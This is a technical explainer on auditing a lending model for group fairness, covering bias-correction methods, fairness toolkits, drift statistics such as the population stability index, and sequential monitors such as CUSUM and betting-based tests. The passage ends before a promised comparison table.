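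The method was tested on public credit, housing and employment data. The gap often varied by about 20 points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, the expected gain from each new one was only hundredths of a point. But the models were trained on samples of 3,000 records, and a large lender may have millions. With more data, retrained models would probably differ less, so the lender should expect smaller gains.

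### How choosing the best result can mislead

The same search can make a biased model pass. Suppose the lender trains 20 candidates, each with a true gap of 11 points, and tests each on a different sample of 10,000 applications. There is a 99% chance that at least one measured gap will be below 10 points, and the lowest will typically be about 8.7. If all the candidates share one test set, their errors are partly correlated, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

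Black, Gillis and Hall call this "d-hacking", after "p-hacking", the practice of repeating an analysis until it produces a publishable result. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap between men and women in Boston mortgage data, using ten random divisions into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20.1 points, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But in one division its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A company could present its worst model as its fairest by reporting only that division, or could do so by accident if it tested only once.

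Searching can still produce real improvements. Laufer and colleagues retrained a model up to 100 times on US census data and chose the version with the smallest gap on one dataset. On average, the gap also fell on data they had set aside, with no loss of performance. But the more versions they trained, the less likely they were to choose the truly best one.

The lender should therefore choose between candidate models using, for example, October's applications, and test the chosen model once on November's. If it fails and engineers use the result to change the model, November's data have become part of development, so the next test needs December's applications.

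Limiting the number of bias tests also makes it less likely that a model will look fairer than it is by chance. One bank described by Black and colleagues lets its modellers use an automatic bias estimator without seeing anyone's race, but caps the number of runs. The bank does this for legal reasons, because enough runs would indirectly reveal the data on race.

### Correcting a model

If no alternative is good enough, engineers can correct the model before, during or after training.

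*Before training*, they can use reweighing, which gives each past case a weight. To get the weight, they take the number of cases with the same group and outcome that there would be if repayment were unrelated to group, and divide it by the actual number. In the lender's data, 68% of all applicants repay. At that rate, 1,360 of the 2,000 people in group B would repay instead of 1,200, so each group B repayer gets a weight of 1,360 ÷ 1,200 = 1.13. Each group B defaulter gets 640 ÷ 800 = 0.80. The weights for group A are 0.97 for repayers and 1.07 for defaulters. Reweighing makes sense if the records wrongly count reliable people in group B as defaulters. If the records are right, the model may learn to overestimate that group's chance of repaying.

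*During training*, developers can add a fairness penalty. A larger penalty narrows the gap between groups but usually increases errors. Another technique, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to predict each applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct.

*After training*, they can set a different cut-off for each group:

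1. On applications the model has not seen, engineers calculate each group's approval and error rates at every possible cut-off.
2. They choose what to equalise. Here it is the approval rate, at 60%.
3. They find the cut-off that gives each group that rate. Suppose everyone currently needs a 70% predicted chance of repaying. Group A keeps this cut-off, and group B's falls to 66%, which adds 180 approvals.
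4. If no single cut-off gives exactly the right rate, the software can choose between two cut-offs at random for each applicant near the boundary.
5. They repeat every test on fresh applications, including the tests for measures they did not try to equalise.

If the scores are accurate, about 122 of the 180 extra borrowers will repay and 58 will default. The approval gap disappears, but defaults among group B's loans rise from 11.8% to 14.8%, above the lender's limit of 12%. Group B's true positive rate rises to 85%, slightly more than 5 points above group A's, which also exceeds the lender's limit for that gap.

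Separate cut-offs raise a legal objection of disparate treatment, because two applicants with the same score can get different answers. They also require the lender to know the group of every live applicant, not just those in a test. Many US lenders keep group data out of model development altogether. Black and colleagues found that this caution leads lenders to avoid newer correction methods, and that some firms tell modellers to change a model without showing them the bias analysis. Searching for a less discriminatory model carries less legal risk, because the lender can use group data to choose a model and still apply the same rule to every applicant.

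Making scores more accurate for each group does not reliably equalise errors between groups. In tests on synthetic medical data, Roy and colleagues found that using a separate cut-off for each group reduced the equalized odds difference in all 48 runs, while recalibrating the scores by group reduced it in only 19.

### When separate cut-offs help

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026), published in September, is a broader evaluation of ThresholdOptimizer, a tool in the free software library Fairlearn that sets cut-offs by group. The evaluation covers two or three types of model in each of eight domains, including criminal justice, healthcare, education and two kinds of lending, for a total of 21 model-domain pairs.

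When used to equalise selection rates, the tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 pairs that started above 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5. In agricultural lending, for example, one model's gap rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

The five failures among the large gaps came from how the study measured or fitted the models, and four of them came from tiny groups. Fairlearn's measure compares the groups with the highest and lowest rates, however small they are, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. The gap for logistic regression rose from 54.5 to 71.4 points when every group was included, but fell from 38.5 to 18.7 points among groups of at least 30 people.

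The fifth failure involved a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, applied to students' grades. It had memorised its training data, so cut-offs chosen on those data did not work for new students, and the gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla chose the cut-offs on separate data, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

The study also found that identical runs could give different results. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and using the same seed makes a run repeatable. Narla had fixed the seed for the underlying models, but not the separate seed that ThresholdOptimizer uses to choose between cut-offs. The results became repeatable once Narla fixed that seed too. The lender should store the ThresholdOptimizer seed with the model version, or it may be unable to reproduce a test or a decision.

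The ratio between groups can also improve while the model's decisions get worse. In the consumer-lending data, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income group as for the highest. After correction, the rates were almost equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, although only 20% defaulted. Part of that change may come from the tool's different accuracy target, which Narla did not test separately.

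The result for large gaps is more convincing than the warning about small ones. Two of the eight evaluations use the same law-school data, and counting them once changes 9 of 14 to either 6 of 11 or 7 of 12. But with both measurement checks, all the large gaps fall. The four small gaps come from only two lending datasets, and one of the three increases was from 1.8 to 1.9 points, which could easily be chance. The lender's gap of 9 points lies between the two ranges, where only three pairs started, all from one health survey. Two improved, and the third also improved once Narla chose its cut-offs on separate data. That is too little evidence to predict what would happen to the lender's model.

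### What fairness toolkits do

Fairlearn, a community project, and its best-known counterpart, IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), are free software tools that calculate a model's selection and error rates by group and the differences between groups. The user supplies the model's decisions, the real outcomes and each person's group. AIF360 has about 70 fairness measures.

AIF360 requires the user to name a "privileged" and an "unprivileged" group, while Fairlearn's difference measures usually compare the highest and lowest rates among all groups. With more than two groups, the two libraries can therefore give different gaps for the same model. Both also include methods for reducing bias, such as reweighing and adversarial debiasing in AIF360, and training under a fairness constraint and separate cut-offs for each group in Fairlearn.

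*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined how people use these and 11 similar libraries. A search of the code-sharing site GitHub found 204 projects that actually used at least one. About 71% were for learning or exploration, such as tutorials. Of the 60 that addressed a practical problem, 83% used basic supporting functions, such as counts of false positives, and only 17% directly used a measure of fairness between groups. None used the libraries' measures for subgroups or individuals.

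Some of these projects may have calculated fairness measures with their own code, and public projects are a poor guide to what banks do privately. The study also counted a project that used a fairness library only to convert data into another format. An auditor who finds Fairlearn or AIF360 in a lender's code should therefore ask for the test results, the number of people in each group and a list of every test the lender ran.

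## Detecting drift before outcomes are known

A fault that appears in the lender's model in December may not show up in repayment figures until the following autumn. Suppose the lender makes 1,020 loans to group B in one month, and a quarter of those that will eventually default do so within three months. The group's recorded default rate at three months is then 30 out of 1,020, or 2.9%, although it will eventually reach 11.8%. The lender can fairly compare the 2.9% only with the rate for older loans when they were three months old.

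Until outcomes are known, a monitor has to rely on the application and the model's score, which are what the lender has on the day of the decision. IBM, which sells monitoring software, cites lending as one field where companies need such substitutes for outcomes.

### Error rates when refused applicants have no outcome

The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. If it calculates error rates only from people whose outcomes it knows, everyone in the data has been approved. All 4,480 known good payers in group A and all 900 in group B got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. Every known defaulter also got a loan, so the false positive rate is 100% in both groups too. The calculated equalized odds difference is therefore zero, as it would be for any model, although the true difference for this model is 5 points.

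Any number of the 980 refused applicants in group B might have repaid, so the group's true positive rate could be anywhere from 48%, if all of them would have, to 100%, if none would have. For group A, the range is 58% to 100%. More months of data would not narrow either range.

The lender could narrow these ranges by approving a random 5% of the people it would otherwise refuse. In group B that means 49 people a month, of whom about 15 would repay and 34 would default. Dividing 15 by 5% gives an estimate of 300 people who would have repaid among those the model would refuse, with a margin of error of about 125. After one month, the group's true positive rate is therefore probably between 68% and 84%.

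Missing outcomes also affect the next model. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes "selection effects", in which a system's decisions determine which cases later models learn from. If the lender stops approving people with short payment histories, its next training set will contain almost no such applicants.

### The population stability index

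Banks most often look for drift with the *population stability index*, or PSI, which compares the share of applicants in each score band at two times:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

No term can be negative, so a fall in one band cannot cancel out a rise in another.

Suppose the lender's scores fall into three bands, and both groups start with 30%, 40% and 30% of their applicants in each. Group B, a fifth of all applicants, then moves to 60%, 30% and 10%, while group A stays the same.

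| Score band | Share before | All applicants after | Added to index | Group B after | Added to index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 36% | 0.011 | 60% | 0.21 |
| Middle | 40% | 38% | 0.001 | 30% | 0.03 |
| High | 30% | 26% | 0.006 | 10% | 0.22 |
| PSI | | | 0.018 | | 0.46 |

By the usual convention, an index of 0.02 indicates little change, while 0.46 indicates that the lender may need a new model. The overall index is much smaller than group B's one-fifth share would suggest because, for small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in each band. Even if every applicant in group B fell into the lowest band, the overall index would be only 0.085. The lender therefore has to calculate the index separately for each group.

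### Where the limits of 0.1 and 0.25 come from

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the usual limits for the population stability index to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Lewis. An index below 0.1 calls for no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not tie these limits to a defined size of shift or allow for chance. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, similarly objects that people use the limits without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

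Chance matters because the index is rarely zero even when nothing has changed. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give its approximate distribution in that case, which is a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the two sample sizes. The average is therefore:

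(bands − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

If the lender compares 50 new applicants from a small subgroup with 2,000 earlier ones, the index averages 0.18 with ten bands and 0.04 with three, even when the population has not changed. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, the index for 50 applicants from an unchanged population exceeded the 0.25 limit 24% of the time with ten bands and 2% with five.

They also object that the index calculated from a sample of 500 almost never reached 0.25 when the true index was 0.1. This objection seems weaker, since Lewis did not suggest rebuilding a model at 0.1.

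Limits based purely on chance are too sensitive to replace the conventional ones in large samples. With 10,000 applicants in each month and three bands, random variation alone produces an index below 0.0012 about 95% of the time. The overall figure of 0.018 in the example is 15 times that, so a chance-based limit would have caught the change. But it would also raise an alarm if 1.4% of applicants moved from the top band to the bottom one, a shift hardly anyone would want to investigate. Potgieter and colleagues propose first setting a tolerable shift, such as 5 points in any band, and raising an alarm only when the data show a larger one.

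For tests based on chance, Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each sample and at least five expected cases in every band. The index can't be calculated if a band is empty, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The test also detects more real changes with larger samples. When they moved the average of a simulated score by a quarter of its standard deviation, the test detected the shift 32% of the time with 200 cases in each sample and 96% with 1,000.

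### Two alternatives to the index

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, needs no bands when scores are continuous. In the lender's example, it is 0.06 for all applicants and 0.30 for group B. Pooling all applicants shrinks the statistic only in proportion to group B's share, so the change is less diluted than it is in the PSI. A limit set just above the gap expected by chance would catch the overall change. If the scores are already in bands, the standard tables of critical values don't apply, because the gap expected by chance then depends on the share of scores in each band.

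Both statistics examine one variable at a time, so they can miss a change in how variables are related. Suppose half of applicants are young, half have high incomes, and the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations makes up 25% of applicants. A year later, 40% are young with high incomes, 40% are older with low incomes, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. Half are still young and half still have high incomes, so both statistics are zero for age and for income.

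A multivariate distance compares whole applications. One of the best known is *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, which starts from a rule for how similar two applications are:

MMD² = average similarity within the old set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If a pair of applications scores 1 when they match on both age and income and 0 otherwise, the result is 0.25 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.09, so the change is visible. Real software scores similarity by distance, and someone has to choose how quickly the score falls as distance grows. This choice affects the result as much as the choice of bands affects the PSI. To allow for sample size, the software repeatedly shuffles old and new cases together and checks how often the shuffled sets differ by as much as the real ones.

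Drift detectors can perform poorly at their default settings. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features. When people's ages rose by up to 20 years, MMD almost never detected the change, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught the largest shifts on up to 90% of days. The PSI, with ten bands and a limit of 0.2, raised false alarms on all 30 days when each day had 50 cases, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and on none with 300. For the other tests, the paper's tables list the same number of false alarms with and without a stricter significance level to allow for testing many features, so they do not support Singh's conclusion that this correction greatly reduced false alarms.

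### Comparing the groups' scores with each other

All these statistics compare the present with the past. FairCanary, a monitoring system (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022), compares the groups with each other in the same period. It measures *quantile demographic drift*, also called quantile demographic disparity in the paper. The software ranks each group's members by score, divides each group into equal parts, such as tenths, and subtracts one group's average score from the other's within each part. This requires group membership data, but no outcome labels or cut-off.

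Suppose the average predicted chance of repaying is 50% in the lender's low band, 75% in the middle one and 90% in the high one. After group B's scores shift, its overall average is 10.5 points below group A's. Counting from the lowest scores, the gap is 25 points in the fourth to sixth tenths, 15 points in the eighth and ninth, and zero in the rest. A reviewer would know to start with the applications in the fourth to sixth tenths.

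Ghosh and colleagues tested the system on an invented model that predicts salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day they introduced a bug that recorded women with postgraduate degrees as ordinary graduates, which cut each of these women's predicted salaries by $20,000. The measure went from near parity ($156 in women's favour) to $8,677 against them, and the system traced most of the change to the education field. They also checked two conventional measures at three salary cut-offs. Only the disparate impact ratio crossed its alarm limit, and only at one cut-off.

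This is a weak test. It treated the salaries as a single group instead of dividing them into tenths, so the measure was just the difference between average salaries. If a fifth of women had postgraduate degrees, as the described data imply, the bug should have lowered women's average by about $4,000, less than half the reported change. The comparison also depends on the limits. The difference in selection rates at the $100,000 cut-off rose from 1 percentage point to 8. A limit of 5 points would have caught this increase, but the chosen limit of 20 did not.

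Quantile demographic drift can't show whether a difference in scores is justified. If group B's applicants have become less likely to repay, an accurate model should score them lower. Equal scores can also be wrong, for example if the model overstates one group's chance of repaying. The researchers who proposed it recommend using it alongside measures that need outcome labels.

### Whether drift means worse decisions

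*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) reports that when a drift score for medical images passed its limit, the model's performance became more variable but did not always fall. For some findings, such as collapsed lung tissue, it sometimes improved. Such an alarm therefore justifies checking the model but is a poor reason to replace it automatically.

*Augur* (2022) proposes a way to find out before release which drift statistics are worth monitoring. Developers make controlled changes to their test data, measure how much the model's performance drops, and see which statistics change with it. They then choose the statistics and limits for the live system. According to Nirujan and colleagues, the study found that Kullback–Leibler divergence, a one-directional version of the PSI, could give an early sign of change. Energy distance, which compares distances between old and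 new cases with distances within each set, gave steadier evidence of lasting damage over time. *Augur* describes its experiments as an initial demonstration, so the lender should copy the procedure rather than the choice of statistics. For example, it could lower recorded incomes in group B's test applications by 10%, then by 20%, and record when the true positive rate starts to fall.

Such tests cover only the changes that someone thought to simulate. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues simulated a loan model and then changed the data in two ways. They made younger applicants tend to have higher incomes, leaving the distribution of income unchanged, and they made age affect who should get a loan. Accuracy and fairness both fell. The loss of accuracy came from the second change, because the model relied almost entirely on income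 and the new link between age and income could hardly have made it less accurate. A multivariate monitor could detect only the first change.

### Estimating performance without labels

Some software goes further and estimates the model's performance. In one method, which IBM uses, a second model learns to recognize the kinds of cases the first model got wrong in its training data, then counts similar cases among live ones. In the example in IBM's *Drift metrics*, a model was 90% accurate in training. If a fifth of new cases resemble the ones it got wrong, the software estimates that accuracy has dropped to 80%. The software turns the check off if the second model is not good enough, so the lender should treat a missing estimate as a warning.

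Another approach uses the model's confidence scores to estimate the true positive rate on the same day, without any labels. If the scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of good payers, including those the lender refuses. Suppose group B's 1,020 approved applicants have an average score of 88.2% and its 980 refused applicants have an average of 30.6%. The lender can expect about 900 good payers among those approved and 300 among those refused, so the estimated true positive rate is 900 of 1,200, or 75%.

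The 30.6% figure is the weak point, because nobody knows whether the scores of refused applicants are calibrated. If 40% of those applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is about 70%. IBM's method has a similar problem when a lender uses it, because the second model can learn about mistakes only from past applicants who got a loan.

A statistic calculated only from applications and scores can't detect concept drift, which is a change in how outcomes depend on applications. For example, next month's applications and scores could be identical whether 12% of group B's borrowers default or, because interest rates have risen, 25% do. The statistic would be the same in both cases. To estimate performance before outcomes are known, a method therefore has to assume something about how outcomes depend on applications, usually that this relationship hasn't changed. Repayments will eventually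 reveal concept drift among approved applicants, but not among refused ones.

### Running the monitor and tracing its alerts

In several of the systems that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, the live service sends a copy of each case to a separate monitoring program and continues without waiting for the result. One phishing detector answered requests in about 50 milliseconds, at 2,300 requests a second, while its monitor found drift within 18 seconds. The detector receives more than 41,000 requests in that time, and the lender takes four months to receive as many applications. Faster software would do little to help the lender detect drift sooner, because the delay comes mainly from waiting for enough people to apply.

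Separation also lets the lender give group data to the monitor without giving it to the model. But the monitor can break while the model keeps making decisions, so the lender needs an alarm that goes off when the monitor's results stop arriving.

When the monitor reports that group B's scores have fallen, someone still has to find out why. Leest and colleagues propose drawing a map of what causes what, from the outside world through the data and the model to the decision. For the lender, the search could go like this:

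1. Check whether the applications changed along with the scores. If they did not, the likely cause is in the model's software, such as the wrong version running.
2. If recorded incomes fell, follow them back through the data pipeline. A fall that affects only one data supplier's records, from the day it changed its format, points to a fault there.
3. If the data are sound, look for an outside cause, such as a large employer closing or an advertising campaign that brought in different applicants.

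When a change has several causes, software can estimate how much each contributed by restoring last month's version of one step in the calculation and measuring how much of the change disappears. Each cause needs a different response. For example, retraining on faulty income data would only carry the errors into the next model.

Knowing about harmless changes in advance prevents some alerts. Seldon, another supplier of monitoring software, describes a detector that ignores expected changes in the mix of cases, such as more political news during an election, and reports only changes that the mix doesn't account for. Leest and colleagues found in their review of monitoring research that engineers often keep such knowledge in chat threads and personal notes, so the next person may investigate the same harmless change again. A shared map could avoid this, but its designers have so far published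 only an outline and a research agenda, with no test of how many useless alerts it would prevent.

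## Detecting a widening gap between groups

The lender can calculate its approval gap on the day of each decision, because this measure needs no outcome labels. It is harder to tell whether the gap has really widened or only changed by chance. An ordinary statistical test is designed for data that is checked once, but monitoring repeats the check every week or even after every application.

### Why repeating an ordinary test misleads

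Suppose the lender runs a weekly test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Retesting all the data collected so far each week doesn't solve the problem, because if the test is repeated enough times, the result will almost certainly cross the 5% level by chance.

Comparing each week's gap directly with the limit is worse because it causes more false alarms. About 460 people in group B apply each week, so the weekly gap has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the true gap stays at 9 points, the measured gap will exceed the 10-point limit in about 18 weeks of the year. DataRobot's *Fairness* describes a commercial monitor that compares fairness scores with a preset threshold and plots them over time. Anyone reading such a chart needs to know how many people each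 point represents.

Correcting for the number of tests makes the lender more likely to miss a real increase in the gap. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, the lender can run each weekly test at roughly the 0.1% level, but then only a measured gap above 18 points triggers an alarm. If the true gap were 12 points all year, the weekly tests would have only a 40% chance of detecting the increase during the year, although the year's combined data would clearly show a gap above 10 points. Over that year, the model would refuse 480 more people in group B than it would with a 10-point gap.

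Small groups make real gaps even easier to miss. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic clinical data, error rates differed between age groups by 11 points on average. But the smallest age group had so few positive cases that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more, and it found no significant difference by age for any of the 16 diseases.

### Scheduled windows with confidence intervals

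Amazon's cloud business sells a monitor called SageMaker Clarify, which checks a model at regular intervals. As AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* explains, the customer chooses an allowed range for a bias measure, such as −0.1 to 0.1, and a schedule, such as every two days. At each check, the software does the following:

1. It calculates the measure from the cases the model processed in the latest window.
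2. It estimates the uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which means drawing many random samples from those cases, with replacement, and recording how much the measure varies between samples.
3. It builds a confidence interval around the measured value, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution.
4. It raises an alarm only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

The method assumes that the cases in a window are roughly independent and numerous enough for the normal approximation. Its guarantee applies to each check separately. With 95% intervals and a true gap of exactly 10 points, each check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The lender would get about one false alarm every 40 months if it checked monthly, but four or five a year if it checked every two days.

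A two-day window would contain only about 130 applicants from group B. If the measured gap were 19 points, the interval would run from about 9.5 to 28.5 points and overlap the allowed range, so there would be no alarm. But the best estimate would be nearly twice the limit, and the interval would overlap the range only because the window is small. The overlap would therefore not imply that the true value is probably within the range, which is how AWS interprets an overlap. The lender should record such a result as "too little data".

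The software can't raise an alarm until the window ends, so the detection delay depends on the window's length. It also evaluates each window separately, so a gap that stays just below the threshold for several windows in a row never triggers an alarm.

### CUSUM

*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, carries evidence from one window to the next. Narla applies it to the gap between groups:

new total = max(0, old total + measured gap − limit − slack)

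The slack is a small allowance that stops minor fluctuations from accumulating. With a limit of 0.10, a slack of 0.01 and an alarm when the total exceeds 0.10, five months might look like this:

| Month | Measured gap | Gap minus 0.11 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12, alarm |

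The total can't go below zero, so a good first month doesn't offset later bad ones. By the time the alarm goes off, the model has refused about 300 more people in group B than it would have with a 10-point gap.

These settings are slow to raise an alarm on monthly data. A monthly check with a 95% interval would have raised one in month two, because the gap of 13 points was above the 12.4 needed. A steady gap of 12 points adds only 0.01 a month to the CUSUM total and would take 11 months to set off the alarm. A steady gap of 10.9 points adds nothing, so the slack in effect raises the lender's limit to 11. The same settings suit weekly data much better, because four times as many excesses accumulate each month.

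The usual measure of a monitor's false alarms is its *average run length*, the average number of steps before an alarm when nothing has changed. Calculating it for ordinary CUSUM requires assuming how the measured gap fluctuates, typically that the values are independent and follow a known distribution. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops CUSUM-style methods with proven bounds on how often false alarms occur, without requiring the user to specify the distribution. In some cases it also proves that the detection delay is close to the shortest possible.

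### Two tests of CUSUM from 2026

Narla tested these CUSUM settings as part of FAPE, a framework for auditing deployed models, on the 21 model-domain pairs from the evaluation of group cut-offs. Each simulation started when the corrected model went into service and widened the gap at a constant rate until it was 60% of the way back to its size before the correction.

The monitor flagged nine pairs within two steps because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.10. It flagged five others seven to eight steps into the simulated shift. Part of that delay came from the design, since the gap started well below the limit and took several steps to reach it. The monitor never flagged the remaining seven, but six of those never exceeded the limit, according to the reported figures. The seventh, a model of students' grades, reached about 0.13, but the simulation ended before it had accumulated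 enough excess to be flagged.

The monitor caught five of the six models that at first met the limit but later breached it. However, all five used the same law-school data, and Narla reports no false-alarm rate.

Roy and colleagues tested KAISEN, their clinical audit system, on simulated patients. They generated patients for 16 diseases from three random seeds, giving 48 runs, and divided each run into 40 windows of 1,200 patients. The monitor tracked the equalized odds difference between patients with Medicaid or no insurance and those with commercial insurance. It used the average of the first eight windows as its reference, with a slack of 0.005, rather than a fixed limit. From window 20, the simulation gradually lowered the model's scores for the disadvantaged group so that the model missed more of their illnesses.

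The alarm level was a multiple of the standard deviation in the first eight windows, and at least 0.15.

| Alarm level | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

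At the middle setting, the model scored about 3,000 patients on average between the start of the shift and the alarm. The averages exclude shifts the monitor missed, so they make strict settings look faster than they are.

The errors depended much more on the random seed than on the disease. At the middle setting, one seed produced all 27 false alarms, and another produced seven of the eight missed shifts. The second seed had the noisiest early windows, which raised its alarm threshold. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not work on another.

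The short baseline probably contributed. The standard deviation between windows was about 0.05, so an average of eight windows has a typical error of about 0.018, more than three times the slack. With a baseline too low by that much, the total would tend to rise even if nothing had changed.

Neither test shows how CUSUM performs in a live service. Both introduced the change themselves, and in KAISEN the patients were artificial too.

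### Tests that stay valid at every look

Another approach is to use an *anytime-valid* test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often someone checks the data or when they stop. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) builds such a test around an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair.

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. For each pair of applicants, one from each group, the test multiplies this wealth by:

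1 + stake × (decision for A − decision for B − permitted gap)

An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0. With a stake of 0.2 and a permitted gap of 0.10, the wealth grows by 18% if the model approves only the applicant from group A. It falls by 2% if both get the same decision and by 22% if the model approves only the applicant from group B. If the true gap is exactly 10 points, these gains and losses cancel out on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and setting off a false alarm. To watch for gaps in both directions, the lender splits the wealth between two bets, which raises the alarm level to 40.

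The guarantee does not require a particular distribution, but the test must set each stake before it receives the next decision, and the true gap must stay within the permitted gap at every step until the change. If the lender has oversampled some applicants, the test can correct for this using each applicant's chance of being included.

If the true gap were 13 points, a constant stake of 0.2 would usually shrink the wealth, because the losses compound, while a stake of 0.06 would make it grow. Chugg and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that adjusts the stake as decisions come in. The range of stakes they give for tests with a permitted gap includes negative values. The lender should rule these out, because they would tend to make the wealth grow when the gap was safely below the limit.

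They prove that, up to a constant factor, the average number of pairs needed is at most:

1/(true gap − permitted gap)² × ln(1/(false-alarm rate × (true gap − permitted gap)²))

Halving the excess over the limit therefore makes the bound somewhat more than four times as large. With a well-chosen stake, the lender's test would detect a 13-point gap in about a month if it compared each applicant from group B with the average of four from group A. A real test would take longer because it has to learn the stake.

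In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms. The betting test stayed within its false-alarm limit and was almost always the fastest at any given false-alarm rate. When the data drifted, even the corrected ordinary test sometimes exceeded its limit.

During long-term monitoring, the gambler may lose money while the model is behaving well and then need time to recover. The CUSUM-style methods of Shin and colleagues address this problem by starting new bets as the data arrive. In exchange, they control how often false alarms occur instead of the chance that one ever occurs. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that controlling the chance of any false alarm, which is the stricter guarantee, often means a longer delay in detection. A lender that expects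 to run a monitor for years and can cope with occasional false alarms will usually prefer to control how often they occur.

The same bets can also produce a *confidence sequence*, a range for the true gap that is valid at every look. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) gives the general construction. For each possible value of the quantity, the test runs two bets, one that the true value is higher and one that it is lower. The range contains every value for which neither bet has reached the alarm level. Unlike an alarm, the range can also show compliance if all of it is below 10 points.

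*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes a different test for an outside auditor who sends cases to a model one at a time. The test compares the best-fitting gap above the tolerance with the best-fitting gap within it, and stops with "reject" or "accept" once one fits the results sufficiently better than the other. With a tolerance of 5 points, it needed an average of about 2,350 cases for a model with a 9-point gap and about 190 for one with a 17-point gap.

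A quarter of the audits at the 9-point gap used up their 4,000 cases without a verdict. At least 70% were inconclusive when true positive rates differed by about 8 points. Pitsiorlas and colleagues took their stopping levels from a classic test and do not claim exact error rates. They also tested fixed models on fixed data, so the results provide little evidence about detecting a change.

### Runtime verification

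*Runtime verification* is a branch of computer science in which software checks a running system against a formally written requirement. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to fairness. The lender's requirement would concern the difference in approval rates between groups A and B, P(approved | A) − P(approved | B). After each decision, the monitor updates its estimate of this difference and an error bound in less than a millisecond.

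The method assumes that decisions come from a *Markov chain*, a process in which the chances for the next event depend only on the current state, and that these chances never change. It offers a *pointwise* guarantee, which gives each interval, taken alone, a 95% chance of being right, and a *uniform* guarantee, which gives a 95% chance that all intervals are right, including future ones. As Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) note in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a pointwise monitor that runs forever will almost certainly be wrong at least once.

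The stronger guarantee makes detection much slower. With t pairs of applicants, the pointwise error bound for the gap is √(2 × ln 40 ÷ t), which is about 6 points after the lender's first month and 1.8 after a year. The uniform bounds are about 13.5 and 4 points. If the gap were 13 points from the first day, the pointwise monitor would take about four months to show that it exceeded 10 points, and the uniform one would take nearly two years. Both are slow partly because the formulas allow for the greatest possible variability in the decisions.

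They are also poorly suited to detecting a change, because they estimate one constant gap from the whole run. If the gap were 9 points for two years and then jumped to 15, the overall average would take nearly five months to pass 10. To avoid this delay, the lender would have to restart the monitor regularly, and would again have to choose a window.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) does allow for change. Its lending monitor tracked a changing bias correctly throughout a simulation and took about 3 microseconds per update. According to Cano and colleagues, the method requires advance knowledge of how each outcome shifts later probabilities, which a real lender rarely has. They also show that no monitor can predict long-run fairness without some assumption, since a model could treat people one way for any length of time and then reverse.

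Some tools make the requirement easier to write. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) uses a short formula that raises an alarm when the largest gap between any two groups exceeds a threshold. *FairMon* (2026) has a graphical interface for editing such formulas and plotting the results. The threshold formula does not allow for chance, so one very small group can set off the alarm.

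### Choosing the window and the alarm budget

The lender can compare designs fairly only if they produce false alarms equally often, so each design in the table averages one false alarm every 40 months when the true gap is exactly 10 points. The delays are approximate and apply when the gap jumps at the start of a window.

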